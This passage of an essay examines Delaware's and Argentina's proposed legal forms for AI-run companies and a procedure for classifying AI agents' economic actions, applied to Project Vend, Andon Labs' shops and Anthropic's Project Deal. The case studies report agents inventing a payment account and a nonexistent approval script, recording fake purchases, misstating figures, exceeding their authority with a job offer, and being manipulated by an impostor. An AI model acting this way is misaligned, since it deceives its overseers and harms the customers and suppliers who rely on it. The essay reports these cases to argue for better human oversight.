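Before an AIC interacts with a counterparty, § 8008 requires it to disclose the name and contact details of the firm behind it, its registration number, and that the firm has a liability shield. It must also explain that the state does not endorse the test, when the test will end, and where to complain. A counterparty that goes ahead after this disclosure accepts that Delaware's Court of Chancery will hear any dispute, so a helmet supplier in Taiwan would have to pursue its $50,000 in Delaware.

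The public filing adds the statement of purpose and the address of a registered agent, an office that accepts court papers for the company. The filing may not include anything else. Neither the filing nor the disclosures show the AIC's bank balance, and records that go to the supervising officials are not open to the public. A supplier can therefore find out whom to sue but not whether the AIC could pay, so the supplier would still have to ask for accounts or a deposit.

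Read literally, the draft also excludes consumers from the trial, perhaps by accident. An AIC may test its business only "with a counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity, and an entity "does not include an individual". The helmet company could therefore sell to shops but not to cyclists. But the disclosures tell counterparties how to complain about consumer protection, so the drafters may have meant to include individuals.

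The programme would last 30 months, and each test would have to finish within 24 months. If a test creates duties that continue after it ends, the firm behind it must perform them or find somebody else who will. If an AIC promised a shop three years of deliveries, the bicycle maker could therefore have to make or arrange the last year's deliveries.

### How limited the owner's liability would be

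Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the incentive to take part is a liability shield. Under § 81-303, an AIC's debts belong to the AIC alone. The member also isn't liable under agency law, or merely because the AIC was its instrument, provided the AIC was "adequately capitalized" at the time of the act or omission. If the AIC has enough capital, the draft therefore removes the two main arguments for holding a deployer to its software's contracts.

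To be adequately capitalised, an AIC must be able to pay its debts on time and continue in business, with enough capital for the business it does. It must also hold a minimum amount of cash, which the Secretary of State would set, and its total assets must exceed its liabilities plus that minimum.

Suppose the minimum is $25,000. When the helmets arrive, the company has $40,000 in cash and $50,000 in stock, and owes $50,000. Its assets of $90,000 exceed the required $75,000. By the time the bill is due, it has only $10,000 and the requirement is the same, so it fails the test by at least $65,000.

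Here the draft departs sharply from ordinary company law. Under § 81-402 the member must make further contributions "as necessary" to keep the AIC adequately capitalised, and § 81-403 lets a creditor enforce that duty on the AIC's behalf. Read literally, these sections let the supplier make the bicycle maker pay the AIC a little over $65,000, enough to cover the whole bill and leave the AIC with its minimum. Limited liability would then protect the owner only while the AIC could pay its own debts.

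This can hardly be what the sponsors want, and § 81-303 supports the opposite reading. Under that section, being the AIC's member is not enough to make anyone liable for its debts, "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise". A court might reconcile the sections by requiring the bicycle maker to restore only the minimum cash. That would cost it $15,000, and the supplier could collect $25,000. Depending on the reading, the supplier gets $10,000, $25,000 or the full $50,000. Legislators should settle this before anyone lends money to an AIC.

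The AIC was adequately capitalised when it ordered the helmets but not when it failed to pay, so the supplier could argue that the failure to pay was an "omission" that occurred after the shield had lapsed. The supplier would still have to persuade the court that the AIC was the bicycle maker's tool or agent, even though the draft makes the AIC a distinct entity.

Even with enough capital, the member is liable in two situations:

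- It used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law. The draft counts a violation as willful if the person should have known that the law prohibited such conduct, so carelessness may be enough.
- It caused or allowed the AIC to do business outside its stated purpose, and knew or should have known this.

The second exception, which Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez leave out of their summary, gives the bicycle maker a reason to read the AIC's log. The manager must record each of its actions, and the member may look at any record, so an owner who never checked would struggle to excuse itself. But the law defines the manager as software that works without routine supervision. The owner therefore has to watch closely enough to notice computer chips on the order list, without supervising so routinely that the software no longer counts as an AI agent.

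A supplier that can't get paid may also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC without adequate capital. Dissolution stops further losses but doesn't supply the missing $40,000. The duty to contribute doesn't help either if the member is itself a company without assets. Applicants have to prove their own finances when they enter the trial, but the draft doesn't require the member to stay solvent afterwards.

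### Argentina's bill

Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to replace much of the country's company law on 29 May 2026. *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the law firm Marval, explains that a company could operate through algorithms or AI agents without employing anyone, provided its name included the word "Automated". A separate form, the decentralised autonomous company, would run through smart contracts, which are programs that carry out agreed steps on a blockchain.

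President Javier Milei and his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, went further when they described the plan in the *Financial Times*, promoting a "non-human corporation". PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* reports that people could own shares in it but would not have to. In Delaware, by contrast, an AIC without a member must dissolve. The difference matters to creditors because a company without shareholders has no owner who could add money.

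The bill itself relies on people more than this suggests. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) lists what the decentralised form would need:

- a human legal representative for acts that require a person's signature;
- a human promoter, with unlimited liability for obligations from the company's formation;
- a human compliance officer, if money-laundering rules apply.

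The helmet supplier would gain little by pursuing the promoter, whose liability ends once the company is properly registered. A representative who signs for a company doesn't normally become its guarantor either. According to legal commentary cited by The Next Web, directors who configure or supervise an AI system would remain answerable for what it does. The supplier might have a claim against a director who let the software order goods that the company plainly couldn't afford, but not merely because the helmets sold badly.

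Sturzenegger defended the plan before the Senate on 24 June. Ybarra (2026), in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*, quotes the minister as seeing no reason to think such companies would be less safe. La Arena's *Bensusán cuestionó sociedades de IA* (2026) reports that Senator Daniel Bensusán, vice-chair of the committee handling the bill, objected that nobody would answer for the harm the companies caused.

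The government gave way on this point in August, which iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) called a retreat. Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, announced that automated companies would need a responsible person. According to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026), this could be a human or a legal person, and the company's management would have to include at least one legal person competent to control the automated systems. The bill was still in the Senate's general legislation committee. On 29 August, Beraza's *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar* (2026) reported that the government was negotiating changes to win votes. A separate bill in the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, also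 covers automated companies and has "human responsibility" in its title.

Bullrich's change may help creditors less than it seems to. If the responsible person can be another company, that company may have no money. "Responsible" could also mean either liable for the company's debts or liable only for failing to control the software. The supplier would get its other $40,000 without proving fault only under the first meaning.

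### Does a company make AI trade safer?

The sponsors in both places argue that a legal form gives outsiders something to sue. Nay, Norm Ai's founder, and Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, think AI agents will trade whether or not legislators act. They expect the trade to move offshore or to anonymous systems beyond any court's reach if America offers no accountable way to do it. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that Patibanda-Sanchez would run the programme and Nay's firm is helping to design it. Delaware would also collect a $1,000 tax each year from each AIC, and an insolvent AIC would have to pay that tax before its other debts.

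The argument depends on what the AIC replaces. A supplier is clearly better off dealing with an AIC that has a named owner and a cash reserve than with an anonymous program that orders helmets and disappears. But the supplier is worse off if the AIC replaces the bicycle maker, which is already liable for its software's orders with everything it owns. The firms most likely to apply are established ones that can pass a committee's review, and most of those are already easy to sue.

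Milei's case rests more on encouraging new business. In the *Financial Times* article, he called limited liability a precondition for AI systems that use independent judgment in unpredictable environments, because owners would otherwise not accept the risk. That is plausible, but capping the owner's share of the risk shifts the rest to others, such as the supplier in the helmet case, who bears $40,000 of it.

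#### Harari and Milei

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that company law depends on a clearly accountable human. Milei had compared the plan to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602. Harari answered that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. He also argued that an AI system may behave recklessly because nobody can send it to prison, and that it would be good at finding loopholes.

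Milei replied on 18 June in Oficina del Presidente's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). He argued that the Dutch company could wage war because the state had given it sovereign powers, which an automated company would not have. He added that humans exploit loopholes too, and that nobody abolished companies after the Enron fraud. If AI-run firms are riskier, he argued, it becomes more important to know which assets a victim can claim. He also saw a contradiction in Harari's view that AI can't be punished but would do anything to avoid bankruptcy, which would be its death. Milei argued that an AI system with that much to lose should be more careful than a human executive.

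Milei is right about the Dutch company, and right that a victim would rather have a company's assets to claim against than nothing. But forming a company doesn't put money in it. Automated firms might face the same penalties as others, as he promises, but a fine on the helmet company would come out of the $10,000 the supplier hopes to get.

Fear of bankruptcy doesn't always make a manager careful, either. Suppose the AI agent can give the supplier the company's last $10,000 and close the company, or put the money into a trade with a 10% chance of returning $60,000 and a 90% chance of returning nothing. The trade returns only $6,000 on average, but it is the company's only chance of survival. It replaces the supplier's certain $10,000 with an expected $5,000. Human owners of failing firms feel the same temptation, and personal liability helps restrain them. Delaware's draft would restrain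 the bicycle maker if it joined in a fraud, but its sanctions would deter the AI agent only to the extent that the agent cares about the company's money.

#### Rajagopalan's alternative

In a paper whose abstract is reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, Shruti Rajagopalan argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. The law has recognised non-human persons for two thousand years, including Roman associations, companies, Hindu idols and Islamic charitable endowments. Each acted through human officeholders whom a court could find, question, prosecute and replace, whereas an AI agent may act without one.

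Rajagopalan tests five legal doctrines, from agency law to strict liability, on three kinds of deployment. In the first, one firm builds and runs the AI agent. In the second, one known firm builds it and another runs it. In the third, nobody can identify the builder or the operator. All five doctrines fail at some point in the third case, because there is nobody to hold responsible. Legal personhood alone would not help, since the plaintiff could name the agent in a lawsuit but would still have no representative to deal with, no assets to claim and no way to stop the agent.

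She would instead borrow from the rules for ships, aircraft, drones and lorries. Her scheme combines registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability throughout the agent's life, and suspension. The bicycle maker might have to show that it had insurance or other funds before its AI agent could buy on credit. The supplier would claim against the bicycle maker and those funds, so the law wouldn't need to create a new kind of company.

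Delaware's AIC has a registered owner, a minimum of cash, a log and an official who can shut it down, so it includes much of Rajagopalan's scheme and is not the bare personhood she criticises. But a state could impose all of these requirements on the bicycle maker directly. The separate company adds only the limit on the owner's losses, so the case for it depends on whether society gains enough from extra experiments to justify putting some of their cost on suppliers.

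#### Independent traders on a blockchain

A more radical proposal would make AI agents economic peers of people on a blockchain, with no company or human owner. Each agent would hold its own cryptocurrency and make deals that smart contracts enforce. It would control its money by holding the secret key, so it would not need a bank account or a place on a register.

This can work if the buyer pays in advance. The helmet agent could lock $50,000 into a smart contract, which would release the money when the helmets arrived. The supplier would then be safer than under either bill. Somebody would still have to tell the program that the boxes contained helmets of the right quality, and the two sides might disagree about that.

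Locking up the money in advance works badly for credit, which was the reason for the default. An agent with $40,000 can't lock up the full price of a $50,000 order. If it promises to pay in 30 days and then doesn't, the supplier has an unalterable record of the debt but no debtor to take to court. A deposit of $10,000 would cover only a fifth of the loss. If a person set up the agent and profits from it, a court may well attribute the order to that person, in which case the agent was never legally independent.

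The supplier's position after the default would be roughly as follows:

| Arrangement | Who owes the $50,000 | What the supplier can reach |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent orders for the bicycle maker | The bicycle maker | All of the bicycle maker's assets |
| Delaware AIC | The AIC | $10,000, and perhaps a further contribution from the bicycle maker |
| Argentine automated company | The company | $10,000, and damages if a responsible person was at fault |
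| Rajagopalan's scheme | The identified responsible person | That person's assets and any compulsory cover |
| Independent agent on a blockchain | Nobody whom a court can readily find | Whatever the agent locked up in advance |

### A status that the deployer chooses

Neither bill uses any of the four criteria to decide when an AI system legally becomes an economic actor. In Delaware, a firm applies, a committee approves, and the AIC exists once the filing takes effect. An AIC could spend its first month sorting files, whereas the bicycle maker's own AI agent remained a tool even though it bought $40,000 worth of frames. In Argentina, use of the word "Automated" would depend on how a company runs its business, regardless of how its individual actions affect outsiders.

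The criteria do reappear in Delaware's rules on what an AIC owes to others. The duty to disclose begins before the AIC interacts with any other organisation, so it follows the boundary criterion. The AIC consents to the Delaware court's jurisdiction when it enters a transaction, and a transaction is close to a binding commitment. Anyone who loses money by relying on a false filing can recover the loss from those who knew the filing was false. Irreversibility has no comparable role, though applicants must explain how they would stop the software in an emergency.

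Leaving the choice to deployers avoids a hard problem of definition, but they will tend to choose the new status when it suits them, often when a venture is risky enough for the shield to be worth $1,000 a year. The committee can refuse such applicants during the trial, but a permanent law might not provide for one.

The choice also changes which work counts as internal. When the bicycle maker's AI agent reserves 500 cables in the company's warehouse, the message is internal. If the bicycle maker moves that agent into an AIC, the same message passes between two legal persons and may create a debt. A firm that adopts the new form would have to reclassify its software's actions, including some that previously involved no other party.

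## The whole procedure applied to a purchasing agent and to AI-run shops

Most firms will use their AI agents as tools and never form a company for them. They still have to separate the software's internal work from its economic activity, and the four criteria work best as questions asked in a fixed order. The boundary question comes first because it rules out most of the harmless work. The commitment question comes second because a yes is enough to classify the action. The reliance question comes third and takes more judgement. The last question, whether the firm can undo the action, covers the remaining cases.

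| Question | Records that answer it | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the action reach another legal person, directly or through later steps that no human checks? | The legal name behind each recipient, and a list of internal records that trigger payments, orders, published prices or pay | Ask about commitment | Internal tool use |
| Does it give the firm a new duty, or give up one of its rights? | The message, the account terms and any framework contract | Economic action | Ask about reliance |
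| Would a sensible recipient probably act on it, and lose something if it is wrong? | The message, and earlier dealings with the same recipient | Economic action | Ask about undoing it |
| Does it change an outsider's position in a way the firm cannot put right? | The payment method, return terms and duties of confidentiality | Economic action | Contact without economic effect |

If nobody can find the record, the firm should assume the answer is yes until someone does, because overlooking a contract usually does more harm than asking an unnecessary question.

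An economic action does not always need a manager's approval. To decide whether it does, the firm asks again whether it can undo the action and what a mistake would cost. It should ask the same questions about internal work.

A deployer can sort most actions by kind in advance, since nobody can answer four questions by hand for every one. All calls to the address service, for instance, get the same answers. Emails are harder because the AI agent can use the same tool to ask for a price or to accept one, so a person or a program has to look at the text. An auditor also needs a calendar of renewal and objection dates, because a log of actions doesn't show that the agent let a deadline pass.

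### A purchasing agent's month

Suppose the bicycle maker's purchasing agent takes 1,000 actions in June. It may place orders of up to $2,500 by itself, and software holds anything larger until the owner approves it.

| Kind of action | Number | Unusual cases among them |
|---|---|---|
| Internal work, such as updating stock records | 620 | 4 mark invoices as approved, and another program pays them at midnight; 2 delete supplier notes that have no backup |
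| Address look-ups at 2 cents, on an account the owner opened | 240 | None |
| Requests for quotes | 90 | 6 tell the supplier to expect a large order soon; 1 attaches another supplier's confidential price list |
| Orders within the limit | 45 | 17 are for goods the firm cannot return |
| Orders above the limit | 5 | 3 are for goods the firm cannot return |

The boundary question removes 616 actions, which are all the internal work except the four invoice approvals. Of the remaining 384, the 290 look-ups and orders create a duty to pay. The limit makes no difference here, because an order for $2,600 would bind the firm just as one for $2,400 does.

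That leaves the 90 requests for quotes and the four invoices. Six of the requests count because they hint at a large order, and a supplier may rely on the hint. Another counts because it gave a competitor a confidential price list, which the firm cannot undo. Paying the four invoices creates no new debt, but the payments count because the firm may be unable to recall them. The other 83 requests reach outsiders but have no economic effect.

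The procedure therefore finds 301 economic actions. Each criterion on its own would have given a different total:

| Test | Actions it flags | Flagged wrongly | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches another legal person | 384 | 83 ordinary requests for quotes | None |
| Makes a commitment | 290 | None | 11: the hints, invoices and price list |
| Invites reliance | 56 | None | 245: the look-ups, invoices and price list |
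| Cannot be undone | 267 | 2 deletions of the firm's own notes | 36: the returnable orders and the hints |
| All four in order | 301 | None | None |

The reliance test excludes the look-ups because the data service risks only 2 cents on each. The test of whether the firm can undo the action includes them because recovering 2 cents would cost more than 2 cents. The combined test gives no wrong results only because the example has complete records and clear answers.

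Few of the 301 actions need a person to check them. The look-ups cost $4.80 in total, so a monthly cap of $10 is enough. If the 45 smaller orders average $300, even the ones the firm cannot return are not worth checking. If 1% of orders are wrong, half the price of a wrong order is lost and a reviewer catches 80% of errors, a check saves $1.20 on average and costs $2 of the owner's time. On the same assumptions, checking a $6,000 order saves $24 on average, so it is worth doing.

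The owner should therefore check the five large orders, and also the four invoices if they are for about $1,200 each. Those nine approvals would cost $18 of the owner's time, compared with $768 for approving everything that reaches an outsider. Cheaper measures can handle the rest: a standard line in each quote request saying that it is not an order, a filter that blocks other suppliers' documents, and a nightly backup of the notes.

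### Project Vend

In real trials the records are less tidy, and it may be unclear whose software is acting. In spring 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, with a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* explains that the agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack. Anthropic's partner was Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses.

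The model legally owned nothing, although its prompt described it as the owner of the vending machine. Anthropic does not specify whether it or Andon Labs was the seller. A customer who bought a faulty drink would have had a claim against whichever company was the seller.

The shop lost money. Its value fell most steeply when the AI agent bought a lot of metal cubes, which it then sold at a loss. Those sales were commitments. For a time, the agent also told customers to pay into a made-up account on the payment app Venmo. That message created no duty for the shop, but it counts under the reliance question because a customer could have acted on it and sent money to the wrong place.

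Another mistake doesn't count as an economic action because it changed nobody's rights. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and the AI agent only promised to keep the request in mind. The shop missed a profit of up to $85, but the procedure doesn't measure how well the business is run.

The orders for stock are the hardest to classify. The email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the AI agent. If Anthropic was running the shop, an order reached another company, but if Andon Labs was, the company was ordering from itself. The agent's notes could not have shown which was true, because the agent believed it was writing to outside wholesalers.

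#### Promises that nobody reviewed

By August 2025, Andon Labs had AI agents running seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the agents had sold more than $14,000 of goods to over 500 people, and none had made a meaningful profit.

One AI-run shop had a promotion that offered $50 of store credit for $1. A customer asked for $50,000 of credit at that rate, and the AI agent agreed and let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit itself. Andon Labs counted this as a loss of $49,000. The agent also sold a Tesla Cybertruck for $1 in the same promotion. It eventually asked for guidance and cancelled the promotion's orders.

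Store credit obliges the shop to supply goods, so the sale was a commitment. Whoever ran the machine might have avoided honoring it, because any buyer would have known that the price was absurd. But the deployer has to classify the promise when the software makes it, before anyone can make that argument.

People did review purchases. Somebody copied the Slack profile of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an AI agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each, but no order went out because a person still had to complete it. That review protected the company's money, but it came after the agent had made a promise to the customer. The impostor would probably have had no legal claim, but an honest customer who was promised a more plausible price might have had one before any reviewer saw the order.

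Review worked better when an AI agent drafted an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asking to license algorithms for a client with a supposed budget of $1 million. A person read the email and stopped it from being sent, so writing it remained internal work. Sending it would not have committed anyone, but university staff might have spent time preparing for a meeting.

#### The second phase

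Anthropic then used newer Claude models, opened machines in New York and London, and added another AI agent as the shop's chief executive. *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The shopkeeping agent could now browse suppliers' websites and create payment links for customers. It still could not pay, so every purchase had to go through a person.

In one message, the AI chief executive reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a quarterly target of $15,000. It gave the gap as $12,287.25, about $64 too low. The error was harmless, but it is a reason to take totals from the payment system rather than from an AI agent's summary.

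Without a payment tool, the software could still agree to contracts. An engineer asked for a fixed price on onions to be bought in January. The two AI agents were ready to accept a contract for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, or $260, with each side paying the other if the market price moved. Then a colleague pointed out that a 1958 law bans onion futures, and the AI chief executive called off the deal. The procedure would have flagged the acceptance as a commitment but could not have revealed that the contract was illegal.

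The shopkeeping agent also offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the refrigerator. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was well below California's minimum. A deployer that monitors only payments would miss a job offer, even though the offer can cost much more than a case of soft drinks.

### A market with AI agents on both sides

In December 2025 Anthropic ran a week-long marketplace in which AI agents bought and sold the personal belongings of 69 employees. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each received a budget of $100. Their agents then posted offers and haggled on Slack, without anyone approving the deals.

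The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each. The employees met to exchange the goods, and Anthropic settled each person's balance with a gift card. The employees were selling their own belongings, so the parties to each sale were most likely the two employees, while Anthropic owed them the gift cards.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time, and only one was real. The participants did not learn which until they had answered a survey. The messages in the other three contained similar offers and acceptances, but no goods would change hands, so those deals committed nobody. An auditor therefore cannot always tell from the text of a message whether it commits anyone, and in this case would have needed the rules of the experiment.

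One man's AI agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. The purchase matched what he had said in the interview, so he would have struggled to disown it by arguing that the software had exceeded its instructions. Asking him before the deal closed would have taken a few seconds.

A less visible problem appeared in the two simulated markets where some people had a weaker model. The same broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when the stronger model was the seller and $38 when the weaker one was. Across items that sold at least twice, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12, but participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair. None of them lost real money this way, because everyone in the real market had the stronger model.

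The four questions don't detect a poor bargain, since a sale at $38 binds the seller as firmly as one at $65. A deployer that relies on complaints from its own staff may not notice one. It would have to compare a sample of prices with independent quotes to find out.

Electronic contracting statutes have long allowed programs to make binding contracts, so Anthropic's conclusion that legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet" is too strong. It is fairer when applied to cases where one side's software bargains better than the other's.

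### The shop and the café

In 2026 Andon Labs moved from vending machines to staffed premises. It signed a three-year lease for Andon Market in San Francisco and gave an AI agent called Luna, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, $100,000 and a corporate card. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna chose the stock, set prices and hours, and picked the staff, but that Andon Labs formally employs them on guaranteed pay. The lease and the employment contracts therefore bind Andon Labs, and purchases on its card almost certainly do too.

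By September the $100,000 was down to $60,000, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model.

Accounts differ on how much people supervised the shop. The SFGate reporter thought humans had to "rubber stamp" every decision. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the AI agent's voice, says most decisions on suppliers, prices and orders happen without human input. Bank and approval records would be better evidence than either account. Andon Labs is bound either way, but the amount of supervision affects whether anyone had a real chance to stop a bad order.

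In August the shop dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The AI agent had written an attendance policy months earlier and lost track of it. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and assess the worker again. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

The recommendation was internal, and the dismissal was a human decision that ended a contract. But the AI agent had also sent the worker warnings for months. Those warnings reached another legal person, who could reasonably have responded by changing their behaviour or looking for another job. The warnings should be checked even though the software could not dismiss anyone.

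#### Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, run by Mona, an AI agent that uses Google's Gemini model. Daily Sabah reported that the café had taken in more than $5,700 but had less than $5,000 left of its budget of just over $21,000, much of which went on setting up. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that by November customers made fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the AI model cost at least as much to run as the café earned.

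Andon Labs signed the lease itself, according to *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*. The AI agent then arranged electricity and internet contracts and opened accounts with wholesalers. These agreements presumably bind Andon Labs or whichever company operates the café for it.

The agent ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a very small café, and 120 eggs even though it had no stove. When the agent noticed a mistake, it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel the order. By then the café probably depended on the suppliers' goodwill.

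The AI also applied to the police for permission to put seats outside, and included a sketch of a street it had never seen. The police sent the application back. An application doesn't create a contract, but officials are meant to rely on its contents, so the sketch counts as much as a false statement to a supplier would.

Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, objects that such experiments take time from people who never agreed to join them. He wants operators to keep a person involved in every outbound action that affects others. If that included every request for a quote, the bicycle maker's owner would have to approve 384 actions a month instead of nine. But he is right that some mistakes take up outsiders' time, as when a supplier spends an hour undoing an order. The café could have met much of his objection by having a person approve orders for unusual quantities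 and anything addressed to a public authority.

### How a classification goes wrong

A limit on each order doesn't stop an AI agent from placing the same order repeatedly. The café's agent could process only a limited amount of text at once, and an Andon Labs employee told Daily Sabah that it "completely forgets" earlier orders once they drop out of that text. If the bicycle maker's agent did the same and placed 12 orders for gloves at $450 each, the firm would owe $5,400, though every order was well below the $2,500 limit. Signs of this problem are repeated item codes and a monthly total for a supplier that is unusual compared with past months. The payment software should also cap the running total for each supplier and item.

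That total cannot come from the AI agent's notes. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a trial with about 25 Fortune journalists in which an AI agent from Andon Labs recorded items as bought when they had not been. It then ordered everything the night before the event. An auditor who relied on its notes would have found records of purchases that had not happened, and a duplicate order could easily have followed.

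An agent's log may not show the work it passes to sub-agents. Lichtenberg describes Andon Labs' shops as having a lead agent, with others under it for procurement, customer messages and logistics. The lead agent's log may contain only an internal request to "arrange more cables", while the contract with the supplier is in another log. Card charges and invoices that match nothing in the lead agent's log show that records are missing from it. Each sub-agent should carry the original task number and draw on one shared spending limit.

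A manager may approve orders without reviewing them. Two-second approvals and a month without refusals are warning signs, though a very reliable AI agent would also lead to few refusals. The owner can test the review by having a colleague add ten wrong orders to the queue, with a block that stops them from reaching a supplier. Approving orders without review can also weaken the firm's legal position. A firm that wants to escape a surprising order under a rule like Article 8 of the Model Law would find it hard to call the order unexpected after its own manager had approved it.

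Replacing the reviewer with a second AI agent doesn't necessarily help. In Project Vend's second phase, the AI chief executive had to approve all financial decisions. It refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but granted about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic points out that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots.

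An agent may also describe a control that doesn't exist. An AI agent running one of the vending machines told an Andon Labs employee that it used a script to fill an Amazon shopping cart, and that a person then had to click the order button. When pressed, it gave the script's name and inputs, but there was no such script. An auditor should place a test order and see whether anything stops it, rather than ask the software how its approvals work.

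An accurate classification goes out of date when the AI agent gets new tools. In about a year, Andon Labs' agents went from an email tool that reached nobody outside the experiment to a corporate card. In September 2026 the company announced Pion, a platform that gives AI agents email, phone and banking access so that other people can have them run businesses. The Stockholm agent had instructions to ask for new tools if it needed them.

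The change can be much less obvious. Suppose the bicycle maker approves an AI agent only to compare prices in a web browser. Later, an employee uses the same browser to log in to a supplier's site that has the company card on file. The agent can now place orders, although nobody has changed its approval. The firm may not notice until it receives an order confirmation addressed to an agent it lists as internal. The approval should therefore specify every tool, login and card the agent can use, and lapse when that list changes.

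Dealings between affiliates are easy to misread because the same people often run both sides. If the bicycle maker's AI agent labels an order for $12,000 worth of wheels from the sister company as a stock transfer, the order looks internal. At the end of the month, the sister company's books show that it is owed $12,000, but the bicycle maker's books show no matching debt. To prevent this, the firm can attach a company's legal name to every AI agent, inbox, warehouse and bank account. The software then compares those names instead of checking whether the two companies share a manager.
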